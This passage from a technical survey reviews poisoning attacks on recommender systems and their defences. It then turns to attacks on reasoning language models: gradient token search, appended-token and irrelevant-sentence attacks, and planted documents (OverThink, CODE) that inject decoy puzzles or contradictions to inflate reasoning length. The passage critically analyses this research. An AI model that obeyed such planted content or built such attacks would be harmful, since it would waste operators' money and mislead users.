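| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 15% |

The gains are larger on the hidden models than on the surrogate, as expected if the method reduces overfitting. Xie and colleagues credit the method with improvements of 48% on BPR and 27% on matrix factorisation, but those figures match a comparison against no attack. They also added the method to four other attacks and tested all five on three datasets. It raised the average hit rate in all 75 comparisons, so the benefit does not depend on one attack or dataset.

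The sharpness-aware version also helped an attacker who wants to reach only some users. In a test that aimed popular films at women, the top-ten hit rate on BPR was 1.1 percentage points higher for women than for men before any attack. The gap was 1.5 points after Tang and colleagues' attack and 3.6 points after the sharpness-aware version.

These attacks can still reach very few people. On a set of Amazon book ratings with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, the hit rate on BPR was 0.116% without an attack, 0.125% with Tang and colleagues' attack and 0.140% with the sharpness-aware version. At those rates, the sharpness-aware version used more than 500 fake accounts to reach about 13 additional real users, eight more than Tang and colleagues' attack.

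## Newer recommender targets and the defences for recommenders

Fake users have no effect until the site retrains its recommender. But a sequential recommender predicts a person's next click from their recent ones, so an attacker who adds or replaces a few of those clicks changes that person's recommendations at once. Attackers can do this with malware or with a forged request, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site.

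### From a gradient to a real item

A sequential recommender replaces each clicked item with its embedding, a learned list of numbers much like the factors in matrix factorisation. A neural network then uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every item in the catalogue. The attacker can compute a gradient for each embedding but cannot submit an arbitrary embedding, because the site accepts only existing items.

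Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, solve this in three steps, for an attacker who has the model's weights. The program computes the gradient of the loss on the target item with respect to every embedding in the history. It then selects the few clicks with the longest gradients, since changing those should matter most. Finally, it takes a gradient-sign step from each selected embedding $e_i$ and looks for the real item whose embedding points in the most similar direction:

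$$j^* = \arg\max_{j:\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\ge\tau}\; \cos\big(e_i-\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{e_i}\ell),\; e_j\big)$$

The budget has two parts, the number of clicks replaced and the minimum similarity $\tau$ between an item and its replacement.

The last step loses some of the attack's strength. Suppose a clicked item has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient there is (−0.3, 0.8). The sign step moves it to (3, 0), which should lower the loss by about 1.1. If the closest real item is at (2, 0.2), the expected reduction is only 0.64. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, make the same criticism of earlier attacks, which often chose items far from the gradient's direction. Their method instead uses influence functions to estimate how inserting each real item would change the model.

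Attackers can also poison the next round of training by altering real users' histories. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) replaces a few clicks in selected training histories. It uses reinforcement learning with one reward for promoting the target and another for keeping the histories' statistics normal.

### Attacking a hidden sequential recommender

An item can be close to another in embedding space and still make no sense in a person's history. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of an attack that promotes running headphones by inserting a smart speaker into a shopper's history. The speaker raises the headphones' rank but doesn't fit the shopper's habits, so a detector could notice it.

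Their attacker sees only the recommendation lists that the site returns. The first stage uses queries. Starting from a random item, the program asks for recommendations, picks one, adds it to the history and asks again. It then trains a surrogate to reproduce the lists, giving the item in place $j$ a target probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha^{\,j-1}/\tau_b\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight falls from one place to the next and $\tau_b$ how strongly the probabilities differ. A second loss keeps neighbouring items in the right order.

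Zhang and colleagues justify the formula by the way people's attention fades down a list, but this explanation has little support. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.97. With $\tau_b$ at 0.5, that gives first place only 1.6 times the weight of tenth. The surrogate got worse when the weights fell more steeply.

The second stage uses gradients, which the attacker takes from the surrogate. Each candidate item gets a score

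$$S(j) = w_g\,\mathrm{sim}_g(j) + w_s\,s(j \mid i^*)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}_g$ measures how well the item matches the gradient step, $s$ measures how often people choose it together with the target $i^*$, and the weights $w_g$ and $w_s$ add up to 1. The program inserts high-scoring items and can use further queries to check the result on the hidden recommender. The co-occurrence scores come from historical logs, so this attacker needs some real behaviour data as well as queries.

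On MovieLens-1M, the surrogate's top-ten lists agreed with the hidden model's 63% to 76% of the time, depending on the model's design. On the much sparser Amazon Beauty data, they agreed 36% to 47% of the time. For one design on MovieLens-1M, adding the co-occurrence score to an earlier attack raised its success rate only from 81.7% to 81.9%, while using the better surrogate alone raised it to 83.7%.

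The co-occurrence score is therefore useful mainly if it makes the attack harder to notice, and the evidence for that is weak. Zhang and colleagues analyse the history of one MovieLens user. The earlier attack inserted the target film three times among unrelated westerns and old adventure films. Their own attack inserted the target twice and two other films twice each, so a simple check for repeats would catch both attacks.

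### Recommenders that write item codes

Some newer recommenders generate recommendations the way a language model generates text. Identifying an item by its title would be ambiguous, and giving each item a separate number would leave related items with nothing in common. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to represent each item as a short sequence of codes called a semantic ID. A system called TIGER introduced this approach.

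A network can make these codes from an item's description, using a series of codebooks as a neural audio codec does for speech. Similar items often share their first codes. The recommender reads the codes of a user's past items and writes the next item's codes one at a time. With $h$ for the history and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for the codes,

$$P(\text{item} \mid h) = P(c_1 \mid h)\,P(c_2 \mid h, c_1)\,P(c_3 \mid h, c_1, c_2)$$

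If these probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the item's probability is their product, 0.18. The recommendation list consists of the best sequences that a beam search finds.

Semantic IDs are already in commercial use. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta use them as inputs to more conventional ranking models, and the short-video system OneRec generates them directly.

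### AlignPoison

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) poisons this kind of recommender without computing gradients. The attacker can query the recommender, see the item catalogue and add fake histories to the training data, but cannot see the codes or the model. The attack aims to make an obscure target item appear when a user's latest item is a particular popular one, called the trigger.

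Each fake history consists of a short prefix, then the trigger, then the target. The attacker uses queries to choose prefixes. For every candidate $Q$, the program asks the unpoisoned recommender what comes next and notes the trigger's rank $r(Q)$. It also counts how often the prefix's items appear in recommendation lists, as an estimate of their popularity. The prefix's score is

$$U(Q) = \phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\,\mathrm{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

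where $\phi$ is larger for better ranks and the exponents weight the two signals. A good prefix is one that real users often have and that already leads the model towards the trigger. The program samples prefixes with a probability proportional to $\exp(U(Q)/\alpha)$, so that the best ones get most of the fake histories but not all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of Amazon reviews and on MicroLens, a collection of short videos. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the target's top-ten hit rate, measured on histories that end with the trigger. The "optimised" prefixes come from an earlier attack that optimises embeddings and maps them to the nearest items.

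| Data and share of fake histories | Random prefix, no trigger | Random prefix and trigger | Optimised prefix and trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office products, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Office products, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
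| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

Putting the trigger just before the target accounted for most of the effect on the Amazon data. Choosing the prefix helped more on MicroLens and when there were fewer fake histories, but it made almost no difference on office products at 1%. The optimised prefixes did no better than random ones in most tests, but they were designed for a different kind of recommender and a different goal, so this doesn't show that gradients are useless here.

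In one example, the poisoning moved a metal clamp from outside the top 50 to the first recommendation for a user who had just chosen a digital caliper. The attack needs few queries. On MicroLens, a limit of 100 queries gave a gain of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 when the program could test every candidate. Recommendations for histories that did not end with a trigger stayed about as accurate as before, so a site that monitors only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

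### Changing an item's picture or description

Sellers supply their own product photographs and descriptions, and many recommenders use these to score items that have few ratings. An attacker who alters a photograph or description needs neither fake accounts nor access to users' histories. The *AUV-Fusion* (2025) attack combines altered images with user interactions.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, attack the features that a recommender extracts from images and text. With $y_{u,i}$ for the target's score for user $u$ and $y_{u,K}$ for the score of the last item on that user's list, the attacker maximises the average over users of

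$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(y_{u,i}-y_{u,K})$$

The sigmoid function turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A target that scores 2 points below the last item on the list gets 0.12, and one that ties with it gets 0.5. Once the target is well inside a user's list, that user contributes little to the gradient, so other users have more influence on the optimisation.

The researchers chose 100 target items with at most five interactions from each of three Amazon datasets, which had between 19,445 and 39,387 users. A single gradient-sign step on the image and text features clearly raised the targets' top-50 hit rate in all three datasets. The attack was stronger when they optimised it only for the users with the most influence on the image gradient, or only for those with the most influence on the text gradient. These two groups contained mostly different users, so optimising for everyone pulled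 the image and text perturbations towards different goals.

This attacker has the model's weights and alters the extracted features directly. A real seller would still have to find a photograph and a description that produce those features, so the experiment measures the worst case.

Xian and colleagues also propose a defence based on adversarial training. The defender doesn't know which item a seller will promote, so the training program perturbs the features of every item it samples. It also adds a term that aligns the image and text gradients, which makes the training attacks stronger. The method improves robustness but reduces accuracy somewhat. For text alone, other researchers have used a language model to rewrite suspicious descriptions before the recommender reads them.

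### Detecting fake accounts

The most direct defence against poisoning is to remove fake users before training. One method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation among users, then flags accounts that contribute unusually little to those patterns. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of fake accounts.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* that methods that detect and remove fake users depend on assumptions about the attack or on examples of it. When fake users don't match those assumptions or examples, the detector may miss them and remove real customers instead.

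AlignPoison's fake histories got past a detector that spreads suspicion through the links between users and items. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of real users, the detector caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging accounts at random would catch.

### Adversarial training of user and item vectors

Poisoning works by shifting the vectors that a recommender learns for users and items. A defender can therefore train the recommender to tolerate such shifts, without knowing what the fake users look like. With $\Theta$ for all the vectors and $L$ for the ordinary training loss, the new loss is

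$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\Theta) = L(\Theta) + \lambda\,L(\Theta+\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

The second term has weight $\lambda$. The perturbation $\Delta$ applies to the model's parameters, whereas adversarial training for images perturbs the input.

On images, adversarial training usually costs accuracy, but in recommenders it often improves it. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, using a simplified recommender with one item that each user either likes ($r=1$) or dislikes ($r=-1$). The system predicts "like" if the product of the user's vector $u$ and the item's vector $v$ is positive. In this setting, a training step with step size $\eta$ changes the user's vector to

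$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\|u\|}\Big)u + \eta(1+\lambda)\,r\,v$$

The perturbation shrinks the old vector, which gives the user's actual rating more weight in the new vector. Zhang and colleagues prove that the next round of training then gives a lower expected error than ordinary training, whether or not the data contains fake users.

The proof requires users' initial vectors to cluster tightly and $\epsilon$ to be small enough that the bracket stays positive. It also compares the two methods after the same number of rounds. Even with no perturbation, the extra loss term makes each step $1+\lambda$ times as large, so part of the proven advantage comes from faster training.

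The formula also suggests that users should not all get the same perturbation. If $\eta\lambda\epsilon$ is 0.5, a vector of length 2 keeps three quarters of its old value and one of length 1 keeps half, but one of length 0.4 reverses direction. PamaCF, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, therefore limits each user's perturbation to

$$\rho\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{\|u\|-m}{m}\Big)$$

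where $m$ is the average length of the users' vectors and $\rho$ is the same for everyone. A user of average length gets 0.5$\rho$, one of twice the average 0.73$\rho$, and one of half the average 0.38$\rho$.

The test on Gowalla used target venues that were in no user's top 50 recommendations before the attack. The next table gives the average percentage of users whose top 50 included a target afterwards. GraphRfi is a detector that learns to spot fake users while it learns to recommend.

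| Defence | Random fake users | Fake users who like popular venues | Huang and colleagues' attack | Tang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148% | 0.120% | 0.201% | 0.246% |
| GraphRfi | 0.159% | 0.154% | 0.174% | 0.206% |
| Adversarial training, equal sizes | 0.201% | 0.184% | 0.034% | 0.261% |
| PamaCF | 0.070% | 0.064% | 0.021% | 0.079% |

Ordinary adversarial training greatly weakened one attack but seemed to make the other three more effective. Results varied a lot between runs, so those increases may be due to chance. PamaCF weakened all four attacks. On unpoisoned data, it also raised the share of users' held-out venues that appeared in their top 20 recommendations from 11.4% to 13.5%, while GraphRfi lowered it to 10.4%.

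Sequential recommenders need a different version of this defence because the attacker alters clicks. During training, Yue and colleagues replace some items with random mixtures of similar items' embeddings. Their second method uses gradients to search for the most harmful mixture. Both methods prepare the model for points in embedding space that no real item occupies, including those between the items an attacker could choose. Yue and colleagues report that the defences more than halved the changes in performance under attack on several datasets.

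### Defences against the sharpness-aware attack

Xie and colleagues' attack optimises fake users for a slightly altered surrogate model. They tested it on MovieLens-1M against the defences PCA, PamaCF and APT. APT simulates poisoning during training by adding its own fake users, which is meant to make the model more robust.

The hit rate is the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included at least one of five target films. The gap is the women's hit rate minus the men's, in percentage points, under a separate attack that promotes popular films to women. The table's hit rates without an attack are estimates based on the percentage gains that the study reports for Tang and colleagues' attack.

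| | BPR, hit rate | BPR, gap | LightGCN, hit rate | LightGCN, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 1.1% | 1.12 | about 1.5% | 3.51 |
| Attack, no defence | 1.81% | 3.62 | 2.59% | 6.26 |
| PCA | 1.62% | 2.54 | 2.41% | 5.91 |
| APT | 1.54% | 2.79 | 2.53% | 5.74 |
| PamaCF | 1.46% | 2.34 | 2.16% | 5.22 |

Every defence weakened the attack, but none stopped it. On BPR, a form of matrix factorisation, PamaCF removed about half of what the attack had added to the gap. On LightGCN, PamaCF removed less than two fifths and PCA removed about an eighth. These shares are approximate because the study doesn't report whether the defences also change the gap when there is no attack. Among the 6,014 real users, the attack on BPR reached only about 44 extra people without a defence and about 23 with PamaCF.

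Xie and colleagues also plotted LightGCN's user vectors. Fake users from Tang and colleagues' attack formed tight clusters, while those from the sharpness-aware attack were scattered among real users. They give this as a reason the sharpness-aware attack evades defences. But the PCA detector lowered the LightGCN hit rate from 2.59% to 2.41% for the scattered users and only from 1.86% to 1.84% for the clustered ones, so scattering did not help the attack against this detector.

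A related attack makes recommendations worse for one group instead of promoting an item. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, use reinforcement learning to choose each fake user's items and stated gender, so as to widen the gap in recommendation accuracy between men and women. The attack also worked on recommenders trained to treat the two groups equally.

Most of the evidence about recommenders comes from experiments on public datasets, in which researchers add the fake data and retrain the model themselves. Zhang, Duan and colleagues say they did not attack a deployed service. A live platform can block sign-ups, discard suspicious accounts and combine several models, any of which might weaken an attack. But attackers on a live platform can watch the recommendations and adjust their fake users to the defence, which the attackers in the tests of PCA, APT and PamaCF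 did not do.

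## Making a reasoning model think too long or answer wrongly

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, whereas a recommender that generates item codes writes only a few for each item. The length of this text, called the reasoning trace, varies with the question. An attacker can make the trace longer, which wastes the operator's time and money even if the answer stays correct, or cause an error in it, which can make the answer wrong.

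### What the reasoning trace adds

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to work through a problem in writing. It writes the trace one token at a time, then a marker that ends the trace, then the answer. Each token is normally a random draw from the probabilities the model computes, so one question can lead to many different traces. With $x$ for the question, $r$ for a trace and $y$ for the answer, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, write the probability of an answer as

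$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The sum covers every possible trace, but the model writes only one of them. The cost of a request is roughly

$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\mathrm{question}} + L_{\mathrm{trace}} + L_{\mathrm{answer}})$$

where each $L$ is a number of tokens and $\kappa$ is the cost per token. On hard problems the trace is usually much longer than the answer, so it accounts for most of the cost.

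Later steps in a reasoning trace build on earlier ones. If a model writes that 12 × 15 is 170 and then adds 20, it gets 190 instead of 200. Reasoning models often, but not always, correct such slips. *BadThink* (2025) cites earlier attacks in which small changes to intermediate steps caused a series of further errors.

In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) group attacks that lengthen a reasoning model's trace with older attacks that slow down object detectors and other programs. They point out that a monitor checking only the answers may miss such an attack, because the answers can stay the same.

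### Searching when the input is text

Unlike sound, text can change only by whole tokens. The attacker can compute a gradient for each token's embedding, but the replacement must be a real token, just as a replacement in a sequential recommender must be a real item.

Greedy coordinate gradient search, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If $e(w)$ is the embedding of token $w$, the estimated loss after replacing the token $x_i$ with $w$ is

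$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(x_i) + \nabla_{e(x_i)}\ell \cdot \big(e(w)-e(x_i)\big)$$

One gradient gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the candidates with the lowest estimates, runs the model on them to find their true losses, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It then repeats this with the new text.

Suppose an attacker wants a story-writing model to mention rain and can replace only one word of the prompt, "hill". To keep the arithmetic simple, each embedding is a single number $e$, and the true loss is $6 - 2e + e^2$. The embedding of "hill" is 0, where the loss is 6 and the slope is −2.

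| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 0.5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| cloud | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| piano | 2.5 | 1 | 7.25 |

The gradient ranks "piano" first, but choosing it would make the loss worse. The gradient is measured at "hill" and predicts the loss poorly for a word as far away as "piano". If the program tries the two highest-ranked words, it finds that "cloud" works better and keeps it. The ranking saves only one trial here, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it saves nearly all of them.

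### The Excessive Reasoning Attack

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, used this search to find ten tokens that lengthen the trace when added to the end of a question. It is a white-box attack. (The paper's formula for choosing a token selects the largest estimated increase in the loss, although the attack is meant to lower it.)

The attacker first needs a long target text. Si and colleagues tuned a prompt to make the model write at length and used the resulting outputs, of up to 3,000 tokens, as targets. The attack's loss then combines three objectives.

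One is to make the target text more likely. Many of its tokens, such as "the", are easy to predict from the preceding words alone, so the loss counts only the 1% that depend most on the question. The score for token $y_t$ is

$$S_t = \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A token with probability 0.6 when the model sees the question and 0.02 when it doesn't scores 3.4. One with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 scores only 0.06. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its explanation requires this one.)

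Another aim is to make the model start new lines of thought more often. The program finds the tokens that most often begin sentences in the target outputs, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and raises their probability throughout the text.

The remaining aim is to delay the end, by lowering the probability of the tokens that close the trace and the answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{end}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[P(y_t=\text{end of trace}) + P(y_t=\text{end of answer})\big]$$

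where $T$ is the length of the target. The attack that muted Whisper did the reverse and made the end token come first.

Si and colleagues optimised the attack on two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, one based on LLaMA with 8 billion parameters and one based on Qwen with 7 billion. They used 50 school mathematics problems from each of two collections, GSM8K and Orca-Math. For each problem, they ran the search for 1,000 rounds and tested the resulting tokens on that same problem. The table shows averages before and after the attack when the models always chose the most likely token.

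| Model and problems | Trace, tokens | Whole output, tokens | Time, seconds | Energy, joules | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 839 → 2,074 | 22.2 → 54.9 | 4,712 → 12,827 | 70% → 92% |
| LLaMA, Orca-Math | 344 → 1,575 | 603 → 1,743 | 14.7 → 47.2 | 2,789 → 9,929 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 479 → 1,724 | 11.9 → 42.4 | 2,535 → 8,188 | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen, Orca-Math | 379 → 1,459 | 626 → 1,624 | 15.6 → 39.6 | 2,910 → 9,155 | 86% → 88% |

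The paper reports that the reasoning trace alone grew three to nine times longer. In the ninefold case, Qwen on GSM8K, the answers became shorter, so the whole output grew only 3.6 times and energy use 3.2 times. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. With 50 problems, each one changes accuracy by two percentage points, so only LLaMA's gain of 11 problems on GSM8K stands out.

Ten random tokens shortened LLaMA's traces on GSM8K to 496 tokens, so the optimised tokens mattered there. But on Orca-Math, random tokens lengthened Qwen's traces from 379 to 532 tokens.

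When the attack on LLaMA aimed only at the target text, it produced traces of 1,100 tokens on GSM8K. Adding a second aim, delaying the end of the trace, raised the length to 1,447 tokens, and adding the third raised it to 1,914.

Si and colleagues then tried the tokens they had optimised for GSM8K on four larger models, without using those models' gradients. The table shows the average number of tokens in the whole output.

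| Model | No attack | Tokens optimised on LLaMA | Tokens optimised on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 456 | 753 | 1,103 |
| o3-mini | 385 | 630 | 982 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,269 | 1,182 | 1,528 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,149 | 1,992 | 2,806 |

The attack transferred best when the tokens were optimised on Qwen. Tokens optimised on LLaMA slightly shortened the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Si and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on whether two models split text into tokens in the same way. That doesn't explain why output length increased most, proportionally, in OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which use neither LLaMA's nor Qwen's tokeniser. The paper also reports no transfer results for random tokens, so it's unclear how much of the smaller increases came from the optimisation.

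### Why one fixed trace is a poor target

The attacker wants long traces in general, so the natural quantity to maximise is the average length over all the traces the model might write:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\mathrm{trace}}] = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,|r|$$

where $|r|$ is the length of trace $r$. A loss on one target text can miss this entirely. Suppose a model writes either a short trace of 100 tokens or one of several long traces of 1,000 tokens, and the attacker has chosen one of the long ones as the target.

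| | Short trace | Target trace | Other long traces | Loss on target | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 90% | 1% | 9% | 4.6 | 190 |
| Change A | 90% | 2% | 8% | 3.9 | 190 |
| Change B | 60% | 1% | 39% | 4.6 | 460 |

An optimiser that uses only the loss selects change A, which achieves nothing, over change B, which more than doubles the average length but leaves the loss the same.

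The mismatch is worse for real traces. Even if a model gives every token of a 1,000-token target a probability of 99%, it will write that exact text only about four times in 100,000. The attack therefore works only if raising the target's probability also makes other long traces more likely. The loss terms that encourage new lines of thought and delay the end of the reasoning are less specific, but they also use probabilities computed along the target text.

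The CTC loss avoids a similar problem in speech by adding up the probabilities of all the alignments for a sentence. Reasoning models have no comparable shortcut because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

An attacker can slow a model down with gradient methods by having the model write a long target to aim at, as Si and colleagues' results show. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the case in *OverThink* when they argue that these methods don't work because the attacker has no particular text to aim at. Si and colleagues' attack also worked under random sampling. On GSM8K, sampled traces grew from 476 to 1,437 tokens for LLaMA and from 176 to 1,479 for Qwen. One long target was evidently enough to guide the attack on these small models and short problems.

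### Attacks without the victim's gradients

Most operators of commercial models keep the weights secret, and searching over long outputs is slow even for an attacker who has the weights. Other researchers have therefore optimised attacks using written answers, token counts or a second model. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, 2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that cause wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write questions that take a long time to answer. Kumar and colleagues planted text in documents that a reasoning model reads while answering someone else's question, as did Zhang, Jia and colleagues (*CODE*, 2026).

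| Attack | What the attacker controls | Access during the search |
|---|---|---|
| CatAttack, by Rajeev and colleagues | A sentence added to the question | Black-box: answers from a weaker model |
| ReasoningBomb, by Liu and colleagues | The whole question | Black-box victim, plus an open model whose internal state the attacker can read |
| OverThink, by Kumar and colleagues | Part of a web page or file | Black-box: token counts from the victim or a similar model |
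| CODE, by Zhang and colleagues | One document in a searchable collection | Black-box: answers and token counts from the victim |

### Irrelevant sentences that cause errors

CatAttack uses three language models. One adds text to a mathematics problem without changing the problem, a second answers it, and a third compares the answer with the correct one. Rajeev and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the second model because it is faster and cheaper to run than DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model they wanted to attack.

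DeepSeek-V3 answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems correctly. With up to 20 attempts on each of these, the search found altered versions of 574 that made DeepSeek-V3 fail. DeepSeek-R1 answered 114 of those altered versions wrongly. The researchers checked by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and that about 80% of those had truly misled the model. So roughly half of the 114 apparent successes were real.

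From these, Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences that could be added to the end of any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer. They tested the sentences on 225 other problems. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and a smaller model trained on its outputs went from 2.8% to 8%.

These threefold increases are weak evidence, because the higher figures count a problem as an error if the model answered it wrongly with any of the three sentences. Even without an attack, three independent tries at the normal error rates would produce combined error rates of about 4.4% and 8.2%. Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, so chance may not explain the whole increase, but the results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested number doubled DeepSeek-R1's error rate, adding about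 three wrong answers in 225. According to the abstract of the paper's first version, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error, but the paper's table shows no increase for DeepSeek-R1 and a 24% increase for the smaller model.

The sentences also seemed to lengthen some responses. With them, 16.2% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were more than twice as long as the originals, compared with 9.9% for o1 and 6% for o3-mini. Response lengths vary from run to run, so the sentences may not have caused all of these increases. In Si and colleagues' test, the cat sentence lengthened LLaMA's average trace on GSM8K only from 574 to 668 tokens and did not lower its accuracy.

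### Training a model to write slow questions

An attacker who measures success by running the victim model must wait longer for each test as the attack improves. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the time per question rose from 23 seconds for the weakest attack to 191 seconds for the strongest.

ReasoningBomb replaces these runs with a prediction. An open reasoning model reads the question once, and a small network uses its internal state $h$ to estimate the logarithm of the trace length:

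$$g(h) \approx \log(L_{\mathrm{trace}}+1)$$

Predicting the length of a reasoning trace takes about 0.2 milliseconds, regardless of how long the trace would be. On new questions, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.56, for both the open model and a different one. The predictions are far from exact, but the training mainly depends on identifying which of two questions will take longer, and they did this correctly 71% of the time.

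Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train another reasoning model to write short puzzles that were predicted to produce long reasoning traces. They added a reward for variety, because without it the model kept producing nearly the same puzzle. As with the learned adversary against robot controllers, the attack needs gradients only from the attacker's own networks.

They tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Puzzles limited to 256 tokens each produced outputs averaging 18,759 tokens, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. Other hard questions are a fairer comparison because they also normally need a long trace. Problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, produced 11,926 tokens, and puzzles that the attacker's model wrote before training produced 12,201. Training therefore lengthened the outputs by about half, and most of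 the gap from factual questions existed before training.

### Planted documents that prolong reasoning

An attacker can also slow a model down while someone else is using it. Many applications search for web pages or files related to a user's question and give them to the model along with the question. The attacker writes part of one of those pages without changing the user's question.

OverThink plants an unrelated puzzle, with instructions that give the model a reason to solve the puzzle but leave it out of the answer. The puzzles people find hardest don't always take a model the longest. In one test, three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on Sudokus and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check and redo.

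The puzzles were mainly decision problems in which the model has to calculate the value of several states. A language model wrote variations on the best puzzles so far, and a program scored each one by the average logarithm of the reasoning trace's length over several runs, since the same puzzle can produce traces of very different lengths. On questions about current facts, the attack raised o1's average trace from about 920 to 13,500 tokens without making its answers less accurate. Poisoned files also made coding agents' work up to 17 times longer.

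CODE plants a contradiction instead of a separate task. Each document specifies how many of its statements are true, but its evidence fits a different number. A program then changes the document's style to make the reasoning trace even longer. Zhang and colleagues tested CODE on 200 questions from each of two collections. The table gives average trace lengths for one of them, HotpotQA.

| Model | Normal trace, tokens | With planted document | Increase | Correct answers |
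|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 times | 50% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7 times | 57% → 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 times | 54% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 times | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8 times | 72% → 81% |

The multiples depend heavily on how short the normal trace is. DeepSeek-V3.2's relative increase was a third of DeepSeek-R1's, but the attack added more tokens to its output than to DeepSeek-R1's.

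Accuracy probably rose because each planted document includes the reference answer among several nearby numbers, giving the model information it may not have found otherwise. The results therefore don't show that contradictions leave reasoning unharmed. Zhang and colleagues wrote each document for one known question, and the search system retrieved it every time. An attacker who has to guess what users will ask would succeed less often. OverThink's simplest version avoids this problem by using the same text for any question.

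### What the extra tokens cost

In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a planted puzzle raised the number of tokens from 384 to 10,624. They give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. At that price, a thousand such questions would cost $2,868 instead of $104. However, GPT-5.5 Pro is not among the models they list for these tests. At $10 per million tokens, the same thousand questions would cost about $106 instead of $4.

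Slow questions also take computing time away from other users. Suppose a service receives 90 factual questions and ten ReasoningBomb puzzles, each with the average output length Liu and colleagues measured for its type. The factual questions use 90 × 1,158, or about 104,000 tokens, and the puzzles use 10 × 18,759, or about 188,000. The puzzles are a tenth of the requests but use 64% of the tokens.

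Liu and colleagues found almost the same share in a server test, where hostile requests made up 10% of the total but took 64.3% of the computing time when outputs could reach 32,000 tokens. The server answered 4.28 ordinary requests per minute instead of 8.52. It handled one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many together, so the delay for other users could be quite different there. Gu and colleagues note that the same increase in a model's work may be harmless or may stop a service, depending on spare capacity, time limits and how many users share the hardware.

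## Defences for reasoning models and whether longer reasoning protects them

Long reasoning traces cost money, but they may also make a model harder to mislead. If so, an operator who shortens them to save money could get more wrong answers.

### OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much reasoning they requested and did not train the models to resist attacks. In most tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker wrote. The attacker wanted it to respond with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer.

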